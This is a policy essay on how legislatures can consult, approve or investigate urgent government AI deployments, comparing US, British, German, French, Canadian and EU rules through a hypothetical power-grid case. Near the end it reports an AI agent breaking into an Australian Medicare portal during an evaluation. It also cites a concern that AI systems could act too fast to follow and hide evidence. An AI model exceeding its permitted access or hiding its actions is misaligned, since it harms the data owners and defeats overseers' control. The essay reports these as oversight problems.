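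Briefing only a few members also excludes colleagues who know the subject. Congress chooses the Gang of Eight by party rank and committee seniority, so it leaves out members such as Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

Members could not easily get the missing information from the supplier. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios the company could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude, "or any other AI model", in any specific operation. CBS News reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of the government's own reviews of new models or disclose who took part.

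The worry that staff might leak is a fair but not very strong objection to briefing them, because Congress already has a system for protecting secrets. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes security clearances for congressional staff, a secrecy oath for all House members and employees, and security offices that set the rules for handling documents. If hundreds of officials and contractors already know about an operation, telling two cleared engineers does not make it much harder to keep secret.

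The House Intelligence Committee voted to replace the Gang of Eight procedure in its bill for fiscal year 2010, and the administration threatened a veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2010). The law enacted in October 2010 kept the procedure and did nothing about staff, but it added the 180-day review and the general description for other committee members.

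### The British convention

Britain's government can use armed force without Parliament's consent, but since 2003 it has sometimes consulted the whole House of Commons first. Tony Blair held a vote on Iraq on 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion, when British troops were already in Kuwait. In 2011, the government's *Cabinet Manual* acknowledged a convention that the Commons should have an opportunity to debate before the government commits troops, except in an emergency. That year, the Commons debated military action in Libya two days after the first British strikes.

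The convention had an effect in August 2013, when MPs rejected military action in Syria by 285 votes to 272 and David Cameron dropped the plan that night, although no law obliged him to. Three of his successors have avoided the risk of defeat by ordering strikes without a vote beforehand. Theresa May joined strikes on Syria in April 2018 while the Commons was in recess, and defended them to MPs two days later by citing the need for speed and secrecy. Rishi Sunak ordered strikes on the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024 without a debate, after privately briefing the leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer. Starmer had proposed a law in 2020 that would require Parliament's consent for military action, but as prime minister he ordered strikes in Yemen in April 2025 without seeking it.

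The emergency exception has thus come to cover most single strikes, but the Commons voted before Britain joined the longer bombing campaigns against Islamic State in Iraq in 2014 and in Syria in 2015. This division makes some sense for AI too, since a government can hold a public debate on a system that will run for months, but hardly on something it must do tonight. The convention concerns troops, however, so it wouldn't require a British government to consult anyone before connecting a model to the power grid.

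Parliament also has the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of nine members from both Houses with access to secrets. The prime minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. The Justice and Security Act 2013 generally keeps the committee out of current operations unless the government chooses to involve it, although it seems a natural body to consult in confidence. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. The committee published its report on the strike in April 2017. The nearest British equivalent to a Gang of Eight call is a private conversation with the leader of the opposition, which depends entirely on the prime minister's goodwill.

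### Proposals for a standing group

If a permanent group existed, officials would not have to decide during a crisis whom to consult. The National War Powers Commission, a private body chaired by former secretaries of state James Baker and Warren Christopher, proposed one in 2008. Its draft law would require the president to consult a joint committee of 20 members before any conflict that he expected to last more than a week. The members would be the four party leaders and the senior member from each party on the armed services, foreign affairs, intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers. If secrecy or an emergency prevented prior consultation, he would have to consult them within three days of the conflict's start. Senators Tim Kaine and John McCain introduced a bill based on the plan in 2014, but Congress did not pass it.

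The three-day allowance would be too long for AI, because it is twice as long as the first 36 hours of the power grid case. Two other features are more useful. The committee would have had a permanent professional staff with access to secret material, which would have solved Rockefeller's problem. The commission also wanted the president to meet the committee regularly in quiet times. This would help in an emergency, because members who have followed a subject for months can give a sensible answer in ten minutes, which newcomers to it probably can't.

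Several recent plans would organise Congress's work on AI, though none seems designed for urgent decisions. On 19 November 2026, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus will respond to AI security incidents by bringing together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers. Of these plans, the caucus is the closest to a consultation group, but it is an informal body with no legal right to secret information, and its briefings would follow an incident. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a committee of both chambers to deal with the danger of automated AI research. Before the elections, IAPP reported that House Democrats were preparing their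 own select committee with subpoena power. O'Keefe's proposed expert office could supply the technical staff, though he designed it for slower decisions.

Briefing only specially cleared members would in practice let the executive decide which members could oversee it. Members of Congress have access to secrets because voters elected them, and are not vetted. In 2006 Representative Steve Buyer proposed requiring clearances for members of two House committees, after one member of both had taken bribes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearances Proposed for Some House Members* objected that the vagaries of the clearance process would then matter more than winning an election, and that Congress has no vetting system of its own. It would be safer to clear the staff and let the parties pick the members.

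Congress could set up a modest version without new legislation on war powers. The party leaders could name a dozen members and two technical advisers, one chosen by each party, and have them meet the Pentagon's AI office every few months. The meetings could cover standing notices for foreseeable emergencies. The president could still refuse to call the group, as he refused to call the Gang of Eight in January. But if its members already met routinely, he could no longer claim that assembling them would attract attention.

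The change of majority in January 2027 matters less to a group like the Gang of Eight, which always has four members from each party, than to an ordinary committee. But Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the Democrats will also gain the power to subpoena. Democrats will then be able to compel officials who skip a call to explain why.

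### Hours 0 to 36 of the power grid case

Suppose Congress required consultation before urgent AI deployments, and the secretary of defence expected to sign the approval at hour 30. Thirty hours would be plenty of time to consult members, since Rubio reached seven in one night and the administration briefed about 16 in one evening.

The Gang of Eight would not be quite the right people. The intelligence committees know about foreign hackers, but they don't oversee the Pentagon's operations or the electricity industry. A better list would have 12 members: the four party leaders, and the senior member from each party on the armed services and energy committees of both chambers. The two technical advisers would join them. If one member doesn't answer the telephone, the others should go ahead. (The member Rubio missed in February was reportedly Himes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio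 alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026).)

Secrecy is a weaker objection to consulting legislators beforehand here than it was in Venezuela, because the attackers and the power companies' engineers already know about the attack. Officials would have good reason to protect the timing of the response, and perhaps the model's known weaknesses, but they could describe the plan without revealing either.

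Legislators can't usefully tell the department whether the model is good enough. The advisers can probe that, by asking which version the engineers tested and on what kind of network. Members are better placed to judge which risks the public should bear, and who should answer for them. The calls could run roughly like this:

| Hour | Who takes part | What officials should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The four party leaders | Who should stand in for any member we can't reach? |
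| 12 | All 12 members and both advisers | What should the model never do without a person's approval? When should we have to switch it off? |
| 28 | The same group, with the draft approval in front of them | Do you object to any of these terms, and what would you change? |
| 36 | The same group, in writing | Nothing. Officials report what they changed and what they rejected |

The call at hour 12 matters most because the plan is not yet settled. A member from a rural state might ask whether the model could cut power to a town to protect a city. An adviser might ask whether the model can tell a hospital from an office block. If nobody knew, the department could put hospitals off limits before the model acted on any network. Under a 48-hour notice rule, the committees would not read about a hospital blackout until hour 84.

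Other staff in the secretary's office should make the calls so that the officials running the defence can keep working on it. Two half-hour calls would not delay a deployment at hour 36. If the attack worsened at hour 10, the secretary could skip the second call and sign at once, provided he recorded the reason and rang the group the same day.

The members may also disagree with one another. Even if they all object, the secretary may sign anyway, and the duty to consult gives them no remedy. A written record of their objections would at least spare them from having to keep their own sealed copy, as Rockefeller did. Officials could also set the date of the next call before ending the current one, because consultation should continue for as long as the operation does, as section 3 of the War Powers Resolution requires. In this case the next call should come no later than day 10.

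## Approval by vote, before deployment or soon after it

The secretary of defence can consult twelve members and still sign the order if all twelve object. A duty to get legislators' approval would let them stop him, either before the system is deployed (prior approval) or within a set time afterwards (a confirmation vote). O'Keefe's May 2026 article contains the fullest plan for prior approval of government AI. Several countries' laws on war and emergencies already include confirmation votes, though they weren't written with AI in mind.

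### O'Keefe's approval scheme

O'Keefe proposes that Congress first choose "Protected Use Cases", government functions in which an abuse of AI could threaten the constitutional order and a remedy after the fact would do little good. His main example is a system that searches intelligence, purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends whether to prosecute. It might find thousands of real offences, but a dishonest government could use it against opponents and spare its friends, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out.

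The scheme would then work as follows:

1. Congress bans AI in the Protected Use Cases unless a statute expressly allows it.
2. Congress approves some things in advance. O'Keefe suggests classes of system that are unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow AI, and all development and testing.
3. Agencies build and test prototypes on a generous budget. They brief the committees on progress and ask which tests members want.
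4. The president submits a detailed proposal for one deployment. It describes the models and safeguards, the test results, who may use the system and for what, how others can oversee it, and which later changes the approval should cover.
5. After negotiation, Congress approves the deployment by passing an ordinary law, with whatever conditions it has added. The ban stays in place for every other system.
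6. Federal employees who wilfully deploy a system without approval face civil and criminal penalties, and so do suppliers who wilfully help them.

The budget is generous because suppliers might otherwise refuse to build something that Congress could reject. Congress could also approve a small deployment first and expand it later. For the riskiest systems, it could specify that breaking any condition voids the whole approval.

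O'Keefe models the penalties on the Antideficiency Act, which makes it a crime for officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. Prosecutors appear never to have convicted anyone under that act, which makes it a slightly discouraging precedent. The attorney general, who would have to bring the cases, also works for the president who wanted the deployment. The threat to suppliers may be more effective, because companies also have to worry about the next administration.

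### What an automated executive would lose

O'Keefe argues for a vote because soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse illegal orders, and automation would remove that check. He adds that AI systems could act together too fast for any person to follow, and hide the evidence as they went.

He has argued that developers should build government AI to follow the law. He still thinks so, but he doubts that this is enough, because the law has loopholes that a clever system will be good at finding and could exploit without breaking the law.

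A model trained to refuse unlawful orders might be a more reliable check than a frightened lieutenant. But someone has to verify that it refuses, and it shouldn't be the people who give the orders. This seems the best reason for legislators to vote on a particular system rather than on a general statute about what such systems should do.

The argument is weaker for the first days of the power grid case. The model does not replace a workforce that might have refused an order, because the utilities still employ their engineers and no person could do the model's work at its speed. The argument becomes stronger if the department keeps the system for years and lets the engineers go.

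### Gridlock, expertise and state capacity

O'Keefe accepts that the scheme would require Congress to form detailed views about complicated software at a time when it struggles to pass legislation. To provide expertise, he proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, which would revive something like the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995.

The new office would have separate majority and minority staffs, plus some shared non-partisan experts, so that each party had advice it trusted. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be protected. The staff would run some tests itself but would mostly check tests run by others, including the executive branch. Some staff would have clearances and secure computers for classified systems, and members of Congress could try prototypes on those computers. O'Keefe does not want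 Congress to rely on the executive's testers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because they answer to the branch Congress is supposed to check.

He has less to offer on gridlock. He points out that early Congresses decided the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress still involves itself in large defence purchases, but he concedes that new staff are unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber". He mainly replies that automating the executive without much stronger oversight would be a disaster, so Congress has to do the job however badly equipped it is.

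That reply shows that oversight is necessary, but not that Congress could keep up. Suppose the government ran 20 protected systems and each needed one new approval a year. Congress would have to pass 40 laws in each two-year term, when recent Congresses have passed around 300, many of them trivial. O'Keefe would reduce the load by exempting many agencies and having Congress approve routine changes in advance. Even so, a few disputed systems could wait a long time for approval, and the ban would apply to them while they waited.

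### An emergency under O'Keefe's scheme

O'Keefe borrows his default ban from the Posse Comitatus Act, which forbids the use of regular troops for domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. Congress has allowed it in emergencies through the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops into American cities on his own finding. The Antideficiency Act also has an emergency exception, for unpaid work that protects life or property. O'Keefe's article sets out no equivalent exception for AI.

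In the power grid case, a military model acting on American networks would probably count as a domestic military deployment, one of the candidates for his list. If so, the secretary would commit an offence by switching it on at hour 36. Because the scheme allows and pays for testing, the department might already have a suitable, tested prototype that it was forbidden to use.

An official in that position would be tempted to call the deployment a test. O'Keefe foresees this problem and thinks the law's drafters can manage it. One possible solution is in S. 4656, which exempts testing only in a controlled environment, so the exemption would not cover deployment on a live power network under attack.

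Congress would be too slow to pass a law before a decision at hour 36. It moved about as fast as it ever does after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when both chambers approved the use of force within three days and President Bush signed the resolution a week after the attacks. Haste also affected the resolution's wording. Presidents of both parties relied on it for two decades, including against groups that did not exist when Congress passed it. The scope of an AI law written overnight would probably be just as hard to limit.

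It would be better to vote before the emergency. Using O'Keefe's idea of approving classes in advance, Congress could allow the department to defend power networks during an attack with any model that met certain conditions. For instance, Congress could prohibit the model from cutting off customers without a person's approval, and the permission could expire after a fixed number of days. This resembles a standing notice, except that members would have voted for it. It would not help with emergencies that nobody had foreseen, and for those Congress would have to let the executive act before a vote.

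### Germany's rule for imminent danger

Germany has the most developed law on letting the government act first and parliament vote later. In 1994 the country's constitutional court held that the government generally needs the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, before it sends armed forces abroad. The Parliamentary Participation Act of 18 March 2005 sets out the details (Bundestag, 2005).

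Normally the German government sends the Bundestag a request before a military deployment starts. The request gives the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. Members can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. A request to deploy AI could include most of the same items, with the networks listed instead of the area and the model's permissions instead of the number of soldiers.

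Section 5 of the act lets the government deploy without prior consent if there is imminent danger and no time to wait, or to rescue people whose lives a public debate would endanger. The government must still inform the Bundestag in a suitable way before and during the deployment, and must request consent without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the deployment must end. Under section 8, the Bundestag can also withdraw consent it has already given.

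The act sets no number of days, so much depends on how strictly people read "imminent danger". If officials have been discussing an emergency for days, they could usually have put it to a vote. In September 2018, for example, German politicians were debating whether to join possible allied strikes on chemical weapons sites in Syria. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz und exekutive Eilkompetenz im Kontext rechtlich umstrittener Auslandseinsätze der Bundeswehr* (2018), a paper from the parliament's research service, gave reasons to doubt that the emergency rule would apply. The United States had already asked Germany to contribute, an allied strike that April had shown what the operation might look like, and politicians had been arguing about it for days. The Bundestag had also approved other missions at short notice.

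### The Libya evacuation

In February 2011, as Libya fell into civil war, Germany used two military transport aircraft carrying armed soldiers to fly 132 people, 22 of them German, from the desert town of Nafurah to Crete. The foreign minister telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups the evening before. The operation went smoothly and ended within a day. The Greens, then in opposition, asked the government to seek parliament's retrospective approval. The government refused because it considered the flight humanitarian, and the Greens took it to court.

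They lost, although the court rejected much of the government's argument. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015) held that the flight was an armed deployment, because fighting was a concrete possibility, and that a humanitarian purpose made no difference. But the operation had finished before the Bundestag could have voted, so the Bundestag could neither continue nor stop it, and its legality was for the court to judge. The government therefore did not need a vote.

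It did have a duty to report. The government must tell the Bundestag promptly about the facts and legal reasoning behind its decision, the course of the operation and the outcome. As a rule, the report must be in writing and go to the whole chamber. This is a much larger audience than a Gang of Eight briefing, and it comes when secrecy matters less. (The judges did not decide whether the government had met this duty in 2011, because the Greens had not asked them to.)

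Two other parts of the judgment would be useful in a law on AI. First, the Federal Constitutional Court fully reviews whether the danger was imminent, based on what the government knew at the time. Ministers have discretion over whether a deployment is wise, but not over whether the emergency rule applies. Under S. 4656, by contrast, nobody can overrule the secretary's finding of "extraordinary circumstances". Second, a refusal by the Bundestag is not retroactive, so soldiers sent in an emergency were acting on a valid order and do not become lawbreakers after a later vote. Operators who switched on a model at hour 36 would want the same assurance.

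This rule arguably rewards brief operations, since a government can avoid a vote by finishing before the chamber meets. Most German legal writers had thought that the constitution required a vote even after an operation had ended. The court was probably right that such a vote would have no legal effect, but the point matters less for AI, because software tends to keep running. An evacuation ends when the aircraft land, but the end of an AI deployment is harder to identify, because a paused model that keeps its passwords and network connection could start again in a second. A rule on AI should therefore treat a deployment as finished only once engineers have removed the model's access.

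The German act would not itself cover the grid case, because it applies to soldiers abroad and not to a model running on a server in Germany. Even a deployment abroad might not be covered if it needed no soldiers, since the test is whether soldiers will become involved in armed action.

### Deadlines in other countries

France allows much more time before a vote is required. Under Article 35 of its constitution, the government must inform parliament within three days of the start of a military intervention abroad and explain its aims. Parliament can debate the intervention at that stage but not vote on it. If the intervention lasts more than four months, the government needs parliament's authorisation to continue. If the two chambers disagree, the government can ask the lower chamber to decide.

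*La déclaration de guerre et les interventions armées à l'étranger*, published by the Assemblée nationale, lists seven such votes in the French parliament between 2008 and September 2023. Parliament approved the operation every time, and the vote of January 2009 covered five interventions at once. After one approval, the government never has to ask again, however long the operation lasts. In August 2014 France replaced its mission in Mali with a larger one across five countries, and the paper lists no vote on the new mission. This seems similar to replacing an AI model on day 40 and relying on the approval given for the old one. A bill in the Assemblée nationale describes the rules as not very restrictive, because four months is a long time to operate without a vote.

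Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets one of the shortest deadlines for approval. In an emergency, which can include a threat to the energy supply, ministers can make regulations with the force of law. They must put these regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. If Parliament is away, it must meet within five days. Ministers used other laws even for the covid pandemic, so there is little evidence of how well the procedure works.

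A British department might not need emergency regulations to defend the grid with AI. If the utilities agreed to let the model into their systems, the department could probably rely on their consent, and there would be no regulations for Parliament to vote on.

The American War Powers Resolution is strict in principle, because a military operation is supposed to stop if Congress does nothing. Besides consulting Congress, the president must end the use of armed forces in hostilities within 60 days of the date his report to Congress was due, unless Congress has authorised the operation, extended the period or been physically unable to meet because of an attack. He can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely.

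A military operation doesn't always stop when the deadline for approval passes. In 2011 American forces joined the air campaign in Libya, and the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without Congress's approval ran out in May. The Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", because there were no American troops on the ground and little risk to American lives. In June the House voted against authorising the campaign, and on the same day voted against a bill to restrict its funding. The campaign went on until October.

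American courts have generally declined to settle such disputes, whereas the German court would have decided for itself whether the operation qualified. If the deadline for a confirmation vote on AI depended on a word like "hostilities" that only the executive could interpret, the executive could easily avoid it. "The model can change things on a network outside the department" would be a better trigger because engineers can check it.

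### Canada's nine-day emergency

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) lets the cabinet declare an emergency that takes effect the same day. A "public order emergency", which arises from threats to national security, expires after 30 days unless the cabinet continues it. While it lasts, ministers can take control of public utilities. An attack on the power grid might well qualify if no other Canadian law could deal with it effectively.

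Under Part VI of Canada's *Emergencies Act*, a minister has seven sitting days to present a motion confirming a declaration of emergency, and each House must take it up on the next sitting day. If either House votes the motion down, the emergency ends that day. But the act sets no deadline for the vote, so an emergency that one House never votes on can run for its full 30 days, whereas in Britain it would end within a week.

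Canada has declared an emergency under the act once, on 14 February 2022, in response to truckers and other protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings over covid rules. A minister presented the motion to confirm the emergency two days later, according to openparliament.ca. On Friday 18 February, the police operation to clear the protest closed the parliamentary buildings and forced the Commons to cancel that day's debate, according to CPC(M-L), a small communist party. The debate resumed on Saturday, and on Monday 21 February the Commons confirmed the emergency by 185 votes to 151. The government ended the emergency on 23 February, while the Senate was still debating it.

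The government said the emergency was over. Some observers thought it might lose in the Senate, and outsiders can't tell how much that mattered. At the least, ministers who had to defend the powers every day had a reason not to keep them longer than necessary.

In January 2024 a Federal Court judge, Richard Mosley, ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable, mainly because existing laws could have dealt with the protests. He also found that some of the measures had violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his ruling in January 2026, almost four years after the emergency. The Commons had voted within a week to confirm a declaration that the courts later found unlawful. So a confirmation vote is a poor test of legality, at least when the government can count on enough votes, and is more useful for making legislators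 decide whether an emergency should continue.

Canada's act has several smaller rules that would suit AI. Twenty members of the Commons, or ten senators, can force a debate of at most ten hours on ending the emergency, to begin within three sitting days. When the cabinet asks to continue an emergency, it must list the orders it wants to keep, and either House can strike out individual orders. In the grid example, a similar rule would allow members to let the model keep monitoring for intruders but remove its power to disconnect equipment.

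Secret orders go to a committee of both Houses within two days. Its members swear an oath of secrecy and meet in private, and for 30 days they can cancel or change the orders by their own vote. Without a similar committee, a vote on AI could require members to debate a system's weaknesses in public. The United States could not simply copy this committee, because Congress generally has to pass a law to bind the executive.

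### Approval by a regulator

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for urgent AI use that comes closer to a confirmation vote than any American law, but a regulator rather than a legislature gives the approval. The act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as safety components in the electricity supply, to pass an assessment before they enter service. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority can let a particular system into service before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of infrastructure.

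In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without that permission. They must have a public security reason, or face a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, and they must request authorisation without undue delay, during the use or after it. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all results. The regulator must tell the European Commission and the other member states about authorisations it grants, and they have 15 days to object.

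A regulator can employ engineers, keep secrets and reach a decision at a weekend more easily than a legislature can. It also avoids the charge that politicians are voting by party. But a national regulator is part of the state whose use of the system it is judging, and voters cannot remove it. It also considers only whether the system complies with the act's technical requirements, while legislators might ask whether a government should have such a system at all. Legislators could be given the regulator's finding before they vote.

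The grid case would probably fall outside the act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a civil protection agency ran the same model, Article 46 could apply once the rules for high-risk systems take effect.

The duty to discard results shows why a law on AI should not copy the wording blindly. Discarding makes sense for a list of suspects that the police should never have had. On the grid, however, the results might include the new settings that were keeping the intruder out, and discarding those could let the intruder back in.

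### Emergency orders against companies

American bills on emergency AI powers mostly concern the government's power to stop a company's model rather than to deploy its own. The best example is section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

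The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without warning the company first if the danger left no time. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. To restrict the model for longer, he would need a written finding and a final order, which would last 90 days. He could renew the final order any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the section as the only way any federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, and the bill's text applies that limit to the president too.

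Congress would have no vote on any of this. Within three days of each order, the secretary would have to send a copy with his reasons to the Senate and House commerce and judiciary committees, but not to the armed services committees. He would also have to tell them within seven days of an order ending, and report twice a year on his use of the power.

These orders resemble a confirmation vote only in having an end date, and the secretary alone decides whether to extend a final order. The company can demand a hearing and challenge a final order in court. These rights may be a reasonable substitute for a vote, but the government's own deployments have no such challenger. The U.S. House of Representatives bill does not fill that gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

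The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need temporary power to restrict an AI model, but in return it wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, whichever legal authority the president uses. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to remove Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

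It does not explain how an override would work. If Congress had to pass a law to cancel an order, the president could veto that law, as Trump vetoed the resolutions on arms sales in 2019. Congress would have a far stronger check if an order lapsed unless Congress confirmed it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced in July, would give the Department of Homeland Security similar powers. The department could order a company to slow down, restrict or shut down a dangerous model. The article *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) mentions consultation with two other officials but no role for Congress.

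### Each deadline applied to the power grid case

The table assumes that each rule covered the government's deployment and that its deadline ran from hour 36. As explained above, most of these rules would not really apply.

| Rule | What officials must do first | Latest vote or decision | After day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's scheme | Get a law passed | Before hour 36 | The approval's own terms decide whether the model can stay on and whether it covers the new version |
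| Germany | Inform the Bundestag before and during the deployment, and request consent at once | As soon as the Bundestag can vote | A vote is still necessary, because the system is running |
| Britain | Put the measure before Parliament as soon as practicable | About day 8, if they do so on the first day | The measure lapses about day 31, and a new one needs new votes |
| Canada | Present a motion within seven sitting days | Motion due between days 10 and 13, with no deadline for the vote | The emergency expires about day 31 unless the cabinet continues it and presents another motion |
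| France | Inform parliament by hour 108 | About day 123 | No vote for almost four months |
| War Powers Resolution | Report by hour 84 | Between days 63 and 64, or 30 days later with an extension | No vote until more than three weeks after the model changes |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Ask the regulator without undue delay | No fixed day | The regulator can still refuse, which ends the use at once |
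| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Send four committees a copy by hour 108 | No vote; a provisional order lapses by day 47 | The secretary can issue a final order and keep renewing it |

The British vote would fall on day 8, during the attack. Few members would vote to switch off the grid's defences then, whatever they thought of the model, and they would have little evidence about how it had performed. The French and American votes would come long after the attack. By then the department's staff would depend on the system, and the department would have replaced the model, so members would be voting on a system quite different from the one officials chose at hour 36.

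### Setting the date of the vote

For this case, a deadline about three weeks after deployment looks best. By then, around day 22, the attack would have been over for twelve days, there would be a record of what the model had done, and 18 days would remain before the new version arrived. Three weeks looks convenient because this attack lasted only ten days. If the attack were still going on at day 20, the law could allow one short extension on the secretary's written finding, like the extra 30 days in the War Powers Resolution.

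Because the deployment ends if Congress does not act, a filibuster or a crowded calendar might shut down a system that most members wanted to keep. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting debate and guaranteeing a vote in both chambers. Canada's rule that the motion be taken up on the next sitting day comes close to guaranteeing a vote.

The president's veto matters less under a confirmation vote than under a waiting period, because the president needs the law and will sign it. A simple majority against him in either chamber is enough to end the deployment.

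For the same reason, the French record of seven approvals out of seven doesn't show that an American vote would be a formality. French governments normally had a majority in the lower house, which could make the final decision. In the United States, the party opposing the president can control one or both chambers. The administration might then have to accept conditions to win the vote, or might lose for reasons that have little to do with the model. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the officials who decided at hour 36, and how much harm wrongly cancelling a deployment would do.

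Congress would not want a full vote for every new version, but it could adapt the lighter procedure that Germany's act provides for minor deployments. The government circulates a written request explaining why the deployment is minor, and the Bundestag is taken to consent unless a parliamentary group or five per cent of members demand a proper vote within seven days. In the House of Representatives, five per cent is 22 members. The department could send such a request on day 33 and, if nobody demanded a vote, install the new model on day 40. If the new version had a dangerous capability that the old one lacked, 22 members would presumably notice and demand a vote, provided that somebody with technical knowledge had read the request.

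If legislators vote against the deployment, the statute should allow a few days for an orderly shutdown, because stopping the model suddenly could cause a blackout. Engineers would need to take over the model's tasks, check the changes it had made to the networks and remove its access.

The law would also have to stop the department from switching the system off on day 21 and starting a "new" deployment on day 23. The U.S. House bill has a similar safeguard for provisional orders, which bars the secretary from issuing a second one for the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A new attack on the grid would meet that test, but renaming the system would not.

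## Hearings and investigations after deployment

Legislators keep their ordinary powers over a system after it is deployed, even if no statute required that they be notified or given a vote. They can hold hearings, send in auditors, restrict funding and change the law. But by the time they learn the system exists, officials may already depend on it.

### The tools

Most investigations start with a letter, which an official can ignore. In March, House Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the school in Minab and also asked whether a person had verified the target, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). They could not make him answer because they were in the minority.

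A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In Congress, a committee's majority or its chair must normally approve one. If a witness refuses to comply, Congress can hold him in contempt and refer the case to federal prosecutors, who work for the president. Even a conviction may not produce the information. Rev's *Fauci Contempt Vote*, a transcript of a committee debate about the former government scientist Anthony Fauci, records one opponent's argument that criminal contempt punishes a witness without compelling him to answer. The Constitution also limits what Congress can demand from the executive.

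Audits take longer than hearings but can cover matters that members would not think to ask about. Congress has its own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, and departments have inspectors general, who work inside the executive but also report to Congress. A committee could hold several hearings on civilian casualties without learning that funding had ended for the Pentagon's platform for data on civilian harm. An inspector general found this, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

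Congress can also forbid the department to spend money on a particular use of AI. The president can veto the ban, but Congress can put it in an annual spending bill that he needs. Money for software can come from several accounts. Section 1511 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would let the department pay for software at any stage with funds for operations, procurement or research. If Congress cut only the AI office's budget, a commander could keep a model running on operations money. An effective ban would have to name the activity and cover all funds, including the operators' pay.

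Finally, Congress can pass a law to end the deployment or attach conditions to it. The president could veto this law, as with one passed during a waiting period, but members would have better evidence and no 15-day deadline.

### Routine inspection and response to complaints

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two styles of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, committees routinely inspect a sample of an agency's work to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens, companies and interest groups ways to complain, and investigates when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer to wait for complaints, because this takes less of their time and lets them help people who will be grateful. A shortage of routine inspections therefore does not prove that Congress neglects oversight.

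Waiting for complaints works less well for a government's AI systems. Somebody has to notice the harm, realise that a model caused it and be free to say so. If the system is secret, the people it affects can't know that a model caused the harm, and the people who run it can't easily speak up. Even an organisation with a security team may miss what an AI system has done to it, as Australia discovered in 2026.

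### The Australian inquiry

The Australian case involved an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself), not a government deployment. During an evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

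Most of the dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents that a minister gave to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
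| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive testifies to parliament | 109 |
| 23 November | The minister releases the government's emails and text messages | 157 |

Parliament held the hearing only 26 days after the email. The other 83 days of the delay passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government, so a faster committee would have made little difference.

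The joint select committee on AI has 12 Labor, Liberal and independent members, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who began with an apology.

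Members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon replied that his colleagues had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact technical staff. They had also wanted to understand more of the facts first, but he now thought it better to give notice with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

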